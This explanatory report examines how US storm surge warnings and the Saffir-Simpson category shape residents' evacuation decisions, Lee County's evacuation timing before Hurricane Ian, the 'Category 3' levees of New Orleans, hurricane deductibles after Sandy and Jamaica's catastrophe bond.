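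People still died in storm surges despite good forecasts. Ian's surge killed 41 people in Florida, although surge warnings were in force and many residents had been ordered to leave. According to ABC Action News, all of Helene's surge deaths were in the Tampa Bay area, far from the highest water in the Big Bend. Far more people live around Tampa Bay, and a forecast of 20 feet elsewhere may have made the lower forecast for their area sound survivable. WFSU's *A Florida storm surge forecaster explains the lethal danger of flooding* (2024) reports that officials were still struggling to explain the risk to the public after both storms.

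These cases are not enough to calculate a success rate for the warnings. The hurricane center checks its track and wind forecasts after every season, but Crowe, Cangialosi and Bucci (2024) write in *Watch/Warning Verification for US-Landfalling Tropical Cyclones since 2017* that watches and warnings have not typically been checked against the conditions each area received. Without that check, it is hard to know how often a surge warning covers a place that stays dry.

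### Changes in 2025 and 2026

In 2025 the agency began running P-Surge for Hawaii, including both waves and tides. In June 2026 it extended the surge watches, warnings and flooding map to the main Hawaiian Islands, according to the National Weather Service's *Expansion of Storm Surge Watch and Warning, Potential Storm Surge Flooding Map* (2026). Puerto Rico and the US Virgin Islands already had them.

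A P-Surge upgrade in June 2026 corrected two errors that could make the forecast surge too low. The National Weather Service's *Soliciting Comments on Proposed Changes to the Probabilistic Tropical Cyclone Storm Surge* (2026) explains that the system had stopped some runs too early when a storm was bigger than the stretch of coast on the model's grid, and had begun weakening some storms before they reached land. The upgrade also added the forecast errors from Helene, Milton and two other 2024 storms to the record that P-Surge uses to vary storm tracks.

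Since 2024, forecasters have been able to issue US surge watches and warnings in the advisories between the regular six-hourly ones. Since 2025, they have also been able to start advisories on a developing storm up to 72 hours before surge or strong winds reach land, according to the National Hurricane Center (2025). They can also release the flooding map 72 hours ahead if they are confident in the forecast.

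The usual lead times for the watch and warning are still 48 and 36 hours, as in 2017. An audit by the Commerce Department Office of Inspector General credited the Weather Service with new ways of communicating surge, but found that the hurricane center had not extended its tropical cyclone warnings. Hospitals still have to start evacuating before the center issues a surge warning.

### Deaths from surge, rain and wind

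Rappaport found that storm surge was the leading direct cause of US deaths from Atlantic tropical cyclones between 1963 and 2012. Brennan and colleagues compared his figures with those for the following ten years. They left out Hurricane Maria's deaths in Puerto Rico, which had no specific cause on record.

| Cause of direct deaths | 1963–2012 | 2013–2022 |
|---|---|---|
| Storm surge | 49% | 11% |
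| Flooding from rain | 27% | 57% |
| Wind | 8% | 12% |
| Surf and rip currents | 6% | 15% |
| Accidents at sea | 6% | 3% |
| Tornadoes | 3% | 2% |
| Other | 1% | 1% |

The new maps and warnings may not explain the fall in surge's share of deaths from 49 to 11 percent, because two hurricanes account for most of the surge deaths in the table. In the later period, Ian caused 41 of the 50, according to the hurricane specialist Michael Lowry. Surge from all other storms killed nine people in those ten years, so a study that ended in 2021, before Ian, would have made the warnings look almost perfect.

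10TV, an Ohio television station, reports that Katrina accounted for about 40 percent of all the deaths in the study of the earlier period, roughly 1,100 people, and that most of them died from surge. That implies about 2,750 direct deaths in total, some 1,350 of them from surge. If surge caused at least nine-tenths of Katrina's deaths, all the other storms of those 50 years killed 250 to 360 people by surge, or 5 to 7 a year, compared with an average of 5 a year from 2013 to 2022.

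This calculation is rough. The coastal population has grown, so the risk to each resident has probably fallen by more than the totals suggest, but most of the apparent improvement comes from the absence of another Katrina. The later revision of Katrina's toll to 520 direct deaths would also reduce surge's share of deaths in the earlier period, from 49 to about 35 percent if all the deaths removed had been counted as surge.

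*Continental United States direct Atlantic tropical cyclone fatalities* (Muller, Idzik and colleagues, 2026) attributes 36 percent of direct deaths from 1963 to 2024 to flooding from rain and 33 percent to surge. The study found that rain killed more than one person in 10 percent of storms, and surge in only 3 percent. When so few storms cause deaths, a decade with few deaths is weak evidence that warnings work. PreventionWeb's summary of the study reports no significant fall in deaths from tropical cyclones over time.

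The number and strength of the storms also changed. Of the 21 hurricane landfalls in the United States between 2013 and 2022, 18 came after 2016, so the first four years hardly tested the warnings. Brennan, Pope and Brown report in *Recent Trends in U.S. Tropical Cyclone Fatalities* that more Category 4 and 5 hurricanes struck between 2017 and 2023 than in the previous 54 years. The small number of surge deaths in those years is the best argument for the warnings, but it is limited because a hurricane's category is a poor guide to its surge and some of these storms hit thinly populated coasts.

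The effect of the surge warning is hard to isolate because other improvements came at the same time, including better track forecasts and the rebuilt levees around New Orleans, and no similar coast went without the warning for comparison. A similar problem arises with deaths from carbon monoxide. Florida had none after Ian, following a campaign about generator fumes, but Brennan and colleagues write that it is difficult to determine how much the campaign helped.

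### Rain flooding far from the coast

The share of deaths from rain doubled partly because of Hurricane Harvey, which killed 68 people directly in 2017, 65 of them in freshwater floods in Texas. Harvey was a Category 4 when it made landfall, but most of the rain fell after its winds had weakened. Helene, too, was a Category 4 when it struck Florida, but it had weakened to a tropical storm by the time its rain caused catastrophic floods in the mountains of western North Carolina. Flooding from rain killed 95 people in Helene, more than twice as many as Ian's surge had killed.

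Neither the category nor the surge warning covered this danger. The hurricane center's surge unit forecasts only saltwater flooding, and Asheville, one of the cities that flooded, is more than 200 miles from the sea. People there had to rely on flood warnings from local Weather Service offices and rainfall outlooks from the agency's Weather Prediction Center. Rain still accounts for 54 percent of direct deaths from 2013 through 2024, a period that includes Helene.

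## What residents infer from a category number

Surge maps and warnings help people who look at them, but nearly everyone hears the category, which is based only on the storm's peak wind. To decide whether to leave, residents have to guess the danger at their own house from that number, then judge whether the danger justifies the cost and trouble of going.

Researchers have studied what residents infer from a category number through telephone surveys, interviews and counts of Twitter posts. Most studies recorded what people said they would do without recording whether they did it. Residents also hear the category together with television coverage and evacuation orders, so it is hard to tell which of these changed their minds.

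### The peak wind and the wind at home

Residents who assume that a storm's peak wind will reach their own house usually overestimate the wind they will get. *The Psychology of Misfortune* (2014), a set of slides from the Casualty Actuarial Society, reports on a survey of coastal residents taken the week Sandy approached in 2012. They put the odds of hurricane-force winds at home far above the real odds, though few were particularly worried. The slides attribute the overestimate to television and call it the "Cantore effect", after a Weather Channel presenter who reports from the middle of storms.

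Someone on the edge of a Category 3 hurricane may experience only Category 1 winds but will afterward remember sitting out a Category 3. Stewart (2008), in *Perceptions of Hurricane Destructiveness and Self-Reported Likelihood of Evacuation*, calls this "sub-exposure" and suggests that it makes long-time residents think of themselves as storm-hardy.

The idea is plausible, but Stewart did not test it directly, and his survey of 396 people on the Gulf coast does not support it. People who had lived on the coast for decades reported being as likely to leave as newcomers did.

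### Fear of wind and fear of water

Robert Meyer, a marketing professor at the University of Pennsylvania's Wharton School, and his colleagues surveyed residents by telephone as Hurricanes Isaac and Sandy approached in 2012. *Decision Science Perspectives on Hurricane Vulnerability* (2018) compares their results with those of similar surveys during Earl in 2010 and Irene in 2011.

For each storm, a polling firm called randomly chosen numbers from published listings in coastal zip codes. It completed about 60 interviews in each of nine sessions over roughly three days, and timed the sessions to follow the hurricane center's main advisories. Each interview took about 25 minutes and covered what people knew about the storm, what they thought it would do to their home, and how they had prepared. Only 7 to 10 percent of calls led to a completed interview, and most respondents were homeowners.

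| Storm | People interviewed | Named wind as the greatest threat | Planned to evacuate | Planned to evacuate, among those who said they lived in an evacuation zone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Earl, 2010 | 633 | 79% | 16% | 22% |
| Irene, 2011 | 805 | 61% | 26% | 38% |
| Isaac, 2012 | 355 | 56% | 28% | 30% |
| Sandy, 2012 | 538 | similar to Isaac | 19% | 38% |

Flooding was the main danger to these people in all four storms, but only 6 percent named it in Earl and 11 percent in Irene. Another 10 percent in Earl and 20 percent in Irene named wind and flooding together. About half of those interviewed in these two storms did not know how high the surge near them might be. The share naming wind fell from Earl to Irene and again to Isaac, but the interviewers called a different mix of states each time, so the decline does not show that people were learning.

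People took some account of where they lived, but many of those closest to the sea still named wind as their main risk. During Isaac, 40 percent of those within 500 feet of the water did so, compared with 56 percent of the whole sample.

Meyer told Knowledge at Wharton, the business school's magazine, that these residents had acted sensibly on a mistaken belief. Someone who expects a windstorm should stay indoors and leave the car where it is. In Sandy, only 23 percent of people on the immediate coast had planned where to go if they had to evacuate.

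Residents in Sandy's path had not prepared for a severe windstorm. Of 164 people who said the storm had already reached them or would within six hours, three had put up window protection for it and 18 had permanent protection. Most had bought supplies, but Meyer thinks they were ready for one rough night, not for a flood or two weeks without power.

A strength of these surveys is that they recorded beliefs, plans and reported preparations before anyone knew how the storm would turn out. They provide much weaker evidence of the category's influence, because everyone interviewed could have heard the category, which left no comparison group. *Decision Science Perspectives on Hurricane Vulnerability* attributes people's focus on wind partly to the wind scale, but also to the word "hurricane", which makes people think of hurricane-force wind, and to experience, since most people have felt a strong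 wind but have never seen their street under water.

The preoccupation with wind predates the removal of surge from the categories in 2010. A comparison of Rita (2005) and Ike (2008), which struck when the original scale was still in use, found that people expected less damage from surge than from wind. Other surveys after Katrina, Rita and Ike found that both wind and surge had influenced decisions to leave. But researchers carried out those surveys four or five months after the storms. By then people had seen pictures of New Orleans under water, which may have changed what they remembered fearing.

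Residents give weight to surge when they are asked about it directly. In *Household Evacuation Decision Making and the Benefits of Improved Hurricane Forecasting*, Lazo, Waldman and colleagues asked 80 people in Miami in September 2008 to choose between hypothetical forecasting programs that differed in accuracy and cost. The choices implied that a household would pay about $4 a year to cut the error in surge forecasts from 8 feet to 6, and $1.30 to cut the error in wind forecasts from 20 mph to 15, though the wind figure was not reliably different from zero.

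The Miami residents also rated the damage they expected at home from a major hurricane. Those who expected more wind damage were no more likely to say they would evacuate, while those who expected more flood damage were somewhat more likely to, as emergency managers would want. The sample was so small that the difference for flood damage could easily be due to chance.

### A low category as a low risk

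Hurricane Isaac came ashore in Louisiana as a Category 1 in August 2012, more than two years after storm surge was removed from the categories. Two days before landfall, the National Hurricane Center had forecast a surge of 6 to 12 feet, and most early reports of water levels were within that range. Local officials and reporters still treated the flood as a surprise. *Hurricane storm surge* (Henson, 2012) quotes Billy Nungesser, the president of Plaquemines Parish, as saying, "This is not a Category 1 storm."

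*The lasting impacts of the Saffir-Simpson Hurricane Wind Scale on storm surge* (2021) argues that the public still connects a hurricane's category with its storm surge. The study follows the development of the hurricane center's surge products and concludes that the category still influences what people think and do despite them. That doesn't establish that the scale's old surge column caused this. A resident who never saw the column could work out that stronger wind pushes more water, which is correct for two storms of the same size on the same coast.

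A change of category during a storm shows the category's influence more clearly, because the residents and their houses stay the same. Forecasters downgraded Hurricane Irene before it reached North Carolina in 2011. Researchers later mailed a questionnaire to 601 year-round residents of two coastal counties, and 31 percent replied. *Category change and risk perception* reports that the downgrade had made people feel safer, and that this effect did not differ significantly between areas at more or less risk from wind or surge. Irene's long duration and heavy damage surprised many of them.

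Some of that relief was reasonable, since the wind had weakened, but residents were wrong to extend it to the water. The responses also relied on memory, and only a minority of recipients returned the form. News coverage probably became less alarming as the category fell, which may explain some of the relief.

After Ike, emergency managers reported that residents had stayed because the storm was only a Category 2 or 3. Rebecca Morss and Mary Hayden, of the National Center for Atmospheric Research, interviewed 49 Texas residents five weeks after landfall. *Storm surge and “certain death”* (Hayden and Morss, 2011) reports that most had known Ike might be dangerous, but many had not expected so much flooding, and some felt that its category had failed to convey the risk. Many had prepared mainly for strong wind, according to UCAR's *After the storm* (2011).

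This is consistent with the managers' account but doesn't confirm it. People whose homes have just flooded will naturally find fault with a Category 2 rating, whether or not it influenced them at the time. Hayden pointed to a bias in the other direction in UCAR's *We only talked to survivors* (2011), because anyone who trusted the category and drowned was missing from the sample.

The interviews also covered a Weather Service statement that people who stayed in some areas faced "certain death". About 20 percent said it had helped persuade them to leave, while one man said he stayed to prove it wrong. Close to 30 percent had never heard it.

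Some people seem to use a category as a threshold. In April 2005, four months before Katrina, the polling company Mason-Dixon interviewed 1,100 adults in Atlantic and Gulf coast states (*April 2005 Hurricane Awareness Poll Results*, 2005). It found that 38 percent said they would evacuate before an official order, but 21 percent would do so only for a Category 3 or higher. Ike, with a surge of up to 20 feet, would not have met that condition. The poll recorded intentions when no storm was approaching, and some respondents would surely have decided differently if they had seen roads flooding.

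Lazo and colleagues asked their Miami sample to rate, from 1 to 5, how likely they were to evacuate under a hurricane warning for each of the five categories. Stated likelihood rose with every category. In their regression, the odds of giving a higher answer were about 86 times greater for a Category 5 than for a Category 1.

This is weaker evidence for the effect of the category number than it looks, because the questionnaire also gave the wind speed and storm surge for each category. Some people may have been responding to the surge height. The same people answered for all five categories in turn, which encourages a higher answer each time. The sample was not random, and nobody checked what respondents did in a real storm.

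### Steps that look equal

Average damage rises very unevenly across the five hurricane categories, although numbering them 1 to 5 suggests that each step adds about the same amount of danger. Stewart cites loss records in which, compared with a Category 1 hurricane, a Category 2 did about 7 times as much damage, a Category 3 did 18 times as much, a Category 4 did 98 times and a Category 5 did 144 times.

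Stewart's survey took place in early September 2008, just after Hurricane Gustav and just before Ike. Interviewers told people to rate the damage from a Category 1 hurricane in their community as 1, and to rate the higher categories on a scale up to 1,000. About 40 percent gave ratings that rose in roughly equal steps, while 44 percent gave ratings that rose sharply and then leveled off. Only 16 percent gave ratings that rose by increasing amounts, the pattern Stewart considers correct.

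The other 84 percent probably did not underestimate hurricanes. On average, people rated a Category 2 as more than 100 times as damaging as a Category 1, while loss records suggest it is 7 times as damaging. The people whose ratings followed the "correct" curve gave the lowest damage figures. The upper limit of 1,000 probably also shaped the answers, as Stewart acknowledges, because anyone who started with a high rating soon reached it.

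How common the error appears also depends on how a researcher sorts the curves. For what appears to be the same 2006 survey of 402 coastal residents, Stewart's 2008 report gives the share who saw equal steps as 50 percent in one place and 64 percent in another. *Gulf Coast Residents Underestimate Hurricane Destructive Potential* (Stewart 2011) gives it as 77 percent. Many people do seem to think in equal steps, but the exact proportion is unreliable.

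In an experiment within the same 2008 survey, interviewers described the approaching hurricane to one randomly chosen group by its category alone. They told the other group how much more damage the storm could now do than when it first became a hurricane, such as 18 times as much for a Category 3. Both groups then said how likely they would be to leave if officials recommended it.

For a Category 2 hurricane, people who heard only the category were on average unsure whether they would evacuate, while those who heard the damage figure were moderately likely to. For a Category 3, the averages were "somewhat likely" and "moderately likely", respectively. For a Category 5, the wording made no significant difference.

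Stewart assigned the descriptions at random, so differences in past experience, news coverage or trust in officials are unlikely to explain the result. The other studies cannot rule out those explanations as well. But the phrase "18 times as much damage" is alarming in itself, and may have influenced people who still did not understand how damage grows from one category to the next. Stewart also measured only what people intended to do, not who left when Ike arrived a few days later.

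In Miami, by contrast, intentions rose fairly evenly through most of the scale. The figures from Lazo and colleagues imply that each step up the scale as far as Category 4 multiplied the odds of a higher answer by 3 to 4, while the step from Category 4 to 5 only doubled them.

Public attention jumps sharply between Category 3 and Category 4. In *Hurricanes and hashtags*, Arnold, Dewhurst and colleagues used a 10 percent sample of Twitter posts from 2009 to 2019 to measure how often English-language posts used each Atlantic hurricane's hashtag. After adjusting for deaths and damage, they found that storms that peaked at Category 2 got 1.14 times as much attention as those that peaked at Category 1. The figure was 1.5 times for Category 3, 5.6 times for Category 4 and 4.6 times for Category 5.

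The big increase came between Categories 3 and 4, although forecasters start calling a hurricane "major" at Category 3. The slight drop at Category 5 means little because only six storms in the sample were that strong.

These multiples can't be attributed only to people hearing a category number. News organizations also give stronger hurricanes more coverage, and people may post about what they see on the news. Arnold and colleagues counted posts over a full year, so their totals include posts from the aftermath as well as from the days when people could still prepare. A storm may also have reached its highest category far out at sea.

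Where a hurricane struck also greatly affected how much attention it drew. Maria killed more than 3,000 people in 2017, but attention to its hashtag peaked, as the storm hit Puerto Rico, at less than a fifth of the level for Harvey's and Irma's. Part of the gap may come from counting only posts in English and from the island losing 95 percent of its cell towers.

### Orders, location and past storms

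In decades of evacuation research, the category plays a smaller role than these studies might suggest. *Decision Science Perspectives on Hurricane Vulnerability* reports that a review by Baker found official evacuation notices to be the best single predictor of who left, except possibly for living in a low-lying, exposed area. A later analysis of many studies found that some people leave simply to comply with official warnings, while others leave because the warnings make them expect worse effects at their own home. Lazo and colleagues, citing earlier research, add that small households, families with children and people new to the coast are more likely to go.

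Housing type should also matter, because a mobile home is poor shelter even from moderate wind. Lazo and colleagues found no effect, but only five of their 80 respondents lived in mobile homes.

*Survey finds most coastal Connecticut residents underestimate storm threat* (Dennehy, 2015) describes a Yale survey of more than 1,100 people living within two miles of the shore. Only 21 percent said they would leave for a Category 2 hurricane if they received no official notification.

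Cassie O'Connor, a doctoral student at the University of South Florida, where a team has proposed a replacement for the scale, said earlier research shows that people decide whether to evacuate mostly by the wind scale (Matson, 2025, *USF researchers turn to the public to improve hurricane evacuation messaging*). Her account is hard to reconcile with Baker's review, which gives the category less weight.

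*Reconsidering the Saffir-Simpson Scale* (Paxton, Collins and Myers, 2024) reports that participants in the university's focus groups worried about flooding, tornadoes and surge, so they were evidently not thinking of wind alone. It recommends separate ratings for wind, surge and rain. The focus groups don't establish what residents in general infer from a category number, because they collected opinions from people with time to reflect and didn't measure how common those opinions are or what people do when a hurricane is a day away.

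O'Connor's group also surveyed people affected by the 2024 hurricanes Helene and Milton, and was still collecting answers in June 2025. The online questionnaire asked what had influenced their decisions to stay or leave, so it covers reported behavior in real storms. The effect of the category will be hard to isolate because the two hurricanes struck Florida two weeks apart, and many people decided whether to leave for Milton with Helene's flood fresh in memory.

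Evacuation orders also have limits. As Sandy approached, almost 60 percent of people in threatened areas told Meyer's interviewers that they would evacuate. Once officials issued the orders, the figure fell below 40 percent and kept falling. People kept answering their home telephones at about the same rate, which suggests that the figure didn't fall because those who planned to leave had already gone. It probably fell because leaving had seemed easier when it was only a possibility.

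The slides on the Sandy survey include emails from a woman, nicknamed Fifi, who stayed at her beach house despite a mandatory evacuation order and an invitation from friends inland. After a storm in 1962, neighbors had told her family that houses raised on three cinder blocks had come through fine, so her family used four. No water had come in during the 50 years since. On the morning of October 29 she wrote that there was now lots of water, and then her emails stopped for at least a day. She had thought about flooding and judged the risk by the worst flood she knew of. The emails on the slides don't mention a category.

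Officials often use the category to decide whom to order to evacuate, as New York did when it drew its Zone A for a Category 1 hurricane. A resident who ignores the number but obeys an evacuation order may therefore still be acting on the category indirectly. Surveys that treat orders and category as separate influences attribute that indirect effect entirely to the order.

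## Evacuation plans, levees and insurance tied to categories

Coastal counties decide years before a hurricane which areas they may have to evacuate. On much of the US coast, planners have drawn these evacuation zones by calculating the worst flood that a storm of each category could cause.

### Evacuation zones

To draw an evacuation zone, planners run the SLOSH surge model for many hypothetical hurricanes of the same category, varying their direction, forward speed and landfall point. They then record the highest water level that any run produced at each place. Forecasters call the result a MOM, short for the maximum of the "maximum envelopes of water". The Southwest Florida Regional Planning Council's *Storm Tide Atlas* (2010), which maps modelled flooding for all five categories, became the basis for county evacuation plans around Fort Myers.

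Such a map is useful for planners who must choose shelter sites and evacuation routes without knowing where the next storm will land, but it is a poor forecast of any one storm. On Florida's Gulf coast, a hurricane coming ashore usually pushes water onto the land south of its center and away from the land to the north. The map shows high water on both sides because a different storm in the set flooded the north side.

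The map is also a safe upper limit only if the set includes storms as large as the real one. Lee County (2018), in the emergency plan for the area around Fort Myers, describes its older surge maps as representing an average-size storm, and the maps that replaced them around 2010 as close to the worst case. The new maps greatly increased the time the county needed for an evacuation. Lee County Emergency Management's *Evacuation Clearance Times for Lee County Explained* (2015) gives these figures:

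| Zone | Residents (2010 census) | Hours to clear |
|---|---|---|
| A | 153,117 | 10–10.5 |
| B | 228,608 | 13–14 |
| C | 149,281 | 19–20 |
| D | 36,061 | 27.5–32.5 |
| E | 38,168 | 35.5–40.5 |

About 98 percent of the county's residents lived in one of the five zones. Clearing a zone means getting the last evacuee out of it or into a shelter within the county. If residents had to leave the county, the evacuation would have to start 89 hours before storm-force winds arrived, which is too early to forecast the surge at a particular town with much confidence.

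Until 2010 the county planned for a hurricane one category stronger than the forecast, which emergency managers called the "just in case" approach, and accepted that it would often evacuate people unnecessarily. Adding a category to a map that already showed nearly the worst flood would have meant evacuating far more people. After a review with 33 agencies, municipalities and other organizations, emergency managers adopted a "just in time" approach, which meant waiting for better forecasts. Evacuation is itself dangerous, and WGCU (2022) quotes an estimate that 20 percent of the six million people who left for Hurricane Irma in 2017 didn't need to.

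Lee County also stopped naming its zones after categories, and its *Do you know your Evacuation Zone?* tells residents to learn a letter from A to E instead. Sandy had flooded New York City streets beyond the zone meant for a Category 1 storm, and in 2013 the city replaced its three zones with six so that officials could account for a storm's direction as well as its strength. Planners still sort their SLOSH runs by category, but the new labels let officials choose which zones to evacuate by the surge they expect, and residents of Zone A no longer have a reason to compare the storm's category with the name of their zone.

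### Lee County's decision before Hurricane Ian

Lee County's 2018 plan contained a chart for making that choice. An official looked up a water height and its probability to find which zones to evacuate. The table below gives the lowest water height, in feet, at which the chart called for evacuating each zone.

| Chance of the water height | Zone A | Zone B | Zone C | Zone D | Zone E |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
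| 10% | 6 | 9 | 16 | 21 | 24 |
| 20% | 5 | 9 | 16 | 21 | 24 |
| 30% | 5 | 9 | 12 | 18 | 24 |
| 40–50% | 4 | 8 | 12 | 18 | 24 |
| 60% | 3 | 8 | 12 | 16 | 24 |
| 70–90% | 3 | 8 | 12 | 16 | 22 |

The county's chart is a much better evacuation trigger than a storm's category. It is based on flooding, the hazard that people have to flee, and it accounts for uncertainty by treating a small chance of deep water the same as a good chance of shallower water. It leaves out wind speed, for which the county had a separate procedure. Its weakness is that it "does not address timing issues", as a note above the chart warns.

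Hurricane Ian made landfall in the county at 3:05 p.m. on Wednesday, September 28, 2022. At 11 p.m. that Sunday, 64 hours earlier, the surge models gave a 50 to 69 percent chance of at least 4 feet of water and a 40 to 49 percent chance of at least 6 feet, according to Fox 4. Either probability was high enough to evacuate Zone A, and even a 10 percent chance of 6 feet would have been sufficient. The hurricane center's advisory that night also included a surge of 4 to 7 feet along the county's coast for the first time, according to CNN (2022).

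Charlotte County, just north of Lee County, announced an evacuation at 3 p.m. on Monday for a zone of about 40,000 residents, according to a timeline in the Miami Herald. Lee County waited until 7 a.m. on Tuesday to order people out of Zone A, parts of Zone B and all mobile homes. By then half of the 64 hours had passed. According to Lee County's *Hurricane Ian After-Action Report* (2023), the county added the rest of Zone B at 8:45 a.m. and parts of Zone C at 1:45 p.m. At 6:30 that evening, it sent a text asking residents to be in shelter by 8 p.m.

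County manager Roger Desjarlais said officials had considered an order on Monday, but "given the uncertainty of the path, the timing just wasn't right" (WUSF, 2022). Kevin Guthrie, the head of Florida's emergency management agency, told the Miami Herald that fully evacuating the county would have taken 48 hours, and that 48 hours before landfall Ian was still forecast to come ashore well north of Tampa.

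Ian's track was uncertain. On Monday evening, forecasters were warning of 10 to 15 feet of surge at Tampa Bay and still only 4 to 7 feet in Lee County. But the surge probabilities already included that uncertainty, because a 40 percent chance of 6 feet of water took into account the runs in which Ian missed the county. Officials who saw the probability and then waited because the track might change were counting the same uncertainty twice.

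Guthrie's other point, about the time needed to move everyone, is also wrong about what the chart required. On Sunday night, the chart called for evacuating only Zone A, which covers the barrier islands and low ground along the shore and the Caloosahatchee River. Some critics make the same mistake in arguing against the county. Fox 4 compared the 32 hours between the first order and landfall with the county's figure of up to 41 hours to evacuate, but 41 hours is the time for Zone E, which the county never ordered to evacuate.

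A fairer test compares the time between each order and the 8 p.m. shelter deadline with the time needed to evacuate. Zone A had 13 hours and needed about 10. The rest of Zone B had 11 hours and needed 13 or 14. The parts of Zone C that got an order had 6 hours, while the whole zone needed about 20. People could still drive after 8 p.m., and the county reports few traffic problems, so traffic probably didn't keep many people from leaving. But the later orders left little time for anyone who hesitated, had no car or missed the first message.

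By late Wednesday morning, the forecast had risen to 12 to 18 feet. For the upper end of that range, the chart's threshold for evacuation was a 10 percent chance for Zone C and 30 percent for Zone D. Zone D takes about 30 hours to clear, and Ian was four hours from land. Waiting for a better forecast is reasonable for the outer zones, most of which stay dry in most storms. It is hard to justify for Zone A, because it floods first and the county could have cleared it on Monday without evacuating the other zones.

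Whether the county broke its own plan depends on which part of the plan one reads. Under the surge chart, a given probability "would indicate the need" for an evacuation, but this wording sets no deadline. WGCU reports that even under the "just in time" approach, the plan called for evacuating the most vulnerable coastal areas 48 hours ahead, which would have been Monday afternoon. The county's own review concluded that the timing "aligned with the County's pre-existing plans". Its discussion of the order cites a schedule of countywide decisions and doesn't mention the surge chart. The review recommended telling the public beforehand which thresholds might lead to an order.

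By late October 2022, medical examiners had linked 57 deaths in Lee County to Ian. It is not known how many of those people would have left on Monday. About 6,000 people used public shelters with room for more than 34,000, so many residents went elsewhere or stayed after the order. Two years later, as Hurricane Milton approached, the county ordered everyone out of Zones A and B on Monday and asked people to be somewhere safe by Tuesday evening, according to WGCU's *Don't wait to evacuate* (2024). Milton made landfall two days after the order. That December, the county adopted a new emergency plan, with a notice that its contents are general guidelines that emergency staff can modify.

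### The "Category 3" levees of New Orleans

Engineers who design hurricane defenses have to make decisions much earlier than emergency managers do, and cannot revise them when the forecast changes. In 1959 the US Army Corps of Engineers and the Weather Bureau began work on a model storm called the Standard Project Hurricane, which the Corps used to decide how strong the hurricane defenses of New Orleans should be.

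The model storm predates the Saffir–Simpson scale and does not fit neatly into one of its categories. Its wind speed of 100 mph was Category 2, but other features were closer to Category 4. The Corps generally described the storm as equivalent to a fast-moving Category 3.

Describing a levee as built for a "Category 3" hurricane combines wind speed and water height, which an engineer needs to keep separate because wind speed alone doesn't determine how high the water rises against a particular levee. The label doesn't show how many feet of water the designers expected at a given wall, and only that figure can be compared with the wall's height.

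The "Category 3" label was also easy to misread as a guarantee that a levee would hold in any Category 3 hurricane. Katrina was a Category 3 when it reached Louisiana, and its surge still poured over long stretches of levee. If the design standard had been stated in feet, residents could have seen the danger as soon as the surge forecast came out, though they still wouldn't have known that the floodwalls on the city's canals were weak.

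The choice of storms behind the levee designers' model mattered more than its label. The model's creators wanted a representative hurricane, so they left out the strongest ones, and analysts later excluded Camille as too far from the norm. Berkeley researchers who investigated the levee failures objected that outliers should not be discarded when designing against extreme hazards. A MOM, by contrast, keeps the highest water levels from the full set of storms. The cost-benefit calculation for the levees also ignored what a failure would cost a city, as opposed to farmland. When the Weather Bureau's successor agency recommended a stronger model storm, the Corps did not change its construction plans.

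### Hurricane deductibles after Sandy

A deductible is the part of a loss that a homeowner pays before the insurer pays anything. Many policies near the coast have a second, larger deductible that applies only to hurricanes. In New York it typically ranged from 1 to 5 percent of a home's insured value, according to *Homeowners Will Not Have to Pay Hurricane Deductibles* (Adams, 2012). United Policyholders' *Governor Cuomo Announces Homeowners Will Not Have to Pay Hurricane Deductibles* gives the example of a house insured for $300,000 with a 5 percent deductible, where the owner would pay the first $15,000 of damage.

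Sandy officially stopped being a hurricane two and a half hours before it came ashore in 2012. Insurance Journal (2012) reports that nine states and the District of Columbia declared that hurricane deductibles did not apply. Officials cited the change of status, and some added that their states had recorded no sustained hurricane-force winds and had been under no hurricane warning. Forecasters had avoided hurricane warnings in the Northeast so that emergency managers would not face a confusing switch during evacuations. That decision helped save some property owners thousands of dollars, which their insurers had to pay instead, though forecasters had not made it with insurance in mind.

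The hurricane deductible affected less money than the total damage suggests, because ordinary homeowner's policies in the United States exclude flooding. It mattered mainly for roofs, trees and other wind damage. Some owners also had "wind" or "windstorm" deductibles, which damaging winds can trigger whether or not the storm is a hurricane. Ryan, in *Wind could blow deductibles higher*, warned Long Islanders that these could still apply.

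It is less clear whether officials were applying the insurance contracts or overriding them. Massachusetts said that Sandy had met none of the conditions its insurers required. *Wind deductibles and Hurricane Sandy*, by the actuarial firm Milliman, describes several governors as ordering insurers to waive the deductibles. Either way, officials could settle the question quickly because the Weather Service, which had no stake in any policy, had published the storm's status hour by hour. A rule based on how much of the damage a hurricane had caused would have led to a dispute over every house.

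Since 2013 forecasters have been able to issue hurricane warnings for post-tropical cyclones, so a storm like Sandy could now activate the deductible in policies triggered by a hurricane warning. It still would not do so in policies that require the storm to be classified as a hurricane.

### Jamaica's catastrophe bonds

A catastrophe bond pays out based on a measurement instead of an assessed loss. Investors put up money and earn a high return on it. If a storm meets the conditions in the contract, some or all of their money goes to the insured party. Otherwise, they get it back when the bond matures.

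In 2024 the World Bank issued a $150 million bond of this kind to insure Jamaica for four hurricane seasons. The contract divided the island and the sea around it into 19 boxes, each with its own central pressure threshold. If a storm's center crossed a box while its pressure was at or below that box's threshold, Jamaica would get at least 30 percent of the money, or $45 million. The payment would rise steadily with lower pressures, up to the full amount. Jamaica paid about $10.5 million a year for this cover, according to Ahmed and Rambarran (2024), in *World Bank Should Course-Correct for More Flexible Cat Bond Trigger Conditions*.

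Hurricane Beryl tested the bond within months. In July 2024 it passed just off Jamaica's south coast after approaching as a Category 4 with winds of 140 mph, and the government declared the whole island a disaster area. The bond paid nothing because Beryl's pressure wasn't low enough. It was 959 millibars around the closest approach, and rising. According to Artemis' early analysis, *Jamaica battered by hurricane Beryl, but IBRD catastrophe bond appears safe*, the storm had crossed two boxes, with thresholds of 950 and 940 millibars. The next box had a threshold of 960, so a slightly different track could have brought Jamaica at least $45 million.

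Accounts differ on how close Beryl came to triggering the bond. Fortune's *Hurricane Beryl didn’t trigger a catastrophe bond, delivering a big win* (2024) quotes Robert Muir-Wood of Moody's as saying that the pressure was only "one or two millibars too high in one or two zones". Artemis' figures put it at least 9 millibars too high in the boxes Beryl crossed, and close to the threshold only in the one it missed. Nobody disputes the result, though, and investors value that. One of them, Plenum Investments, told Fortune it liked this kind of trigger because it leaves little uncertainty after a storm.

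Ahmed and Rambarran, who advise a group of climate-vulnerable countries, argue that the trigger was too rigid. They want bonds to combine "hard" triggers such as pressure with "soft" ones such as a declared state of emergency. They point out that the World Bank already does this in a standby credit line for disasters. But a country has to repay a loan, so the lender loses little if the money is released too easily, whereas a bond investor loses the principal. The government that would receive the principal also decides whether to declare an emergency, which could conflict with a standard Ahmed and Rambarran quote, that a good trigger should resist manipulation.

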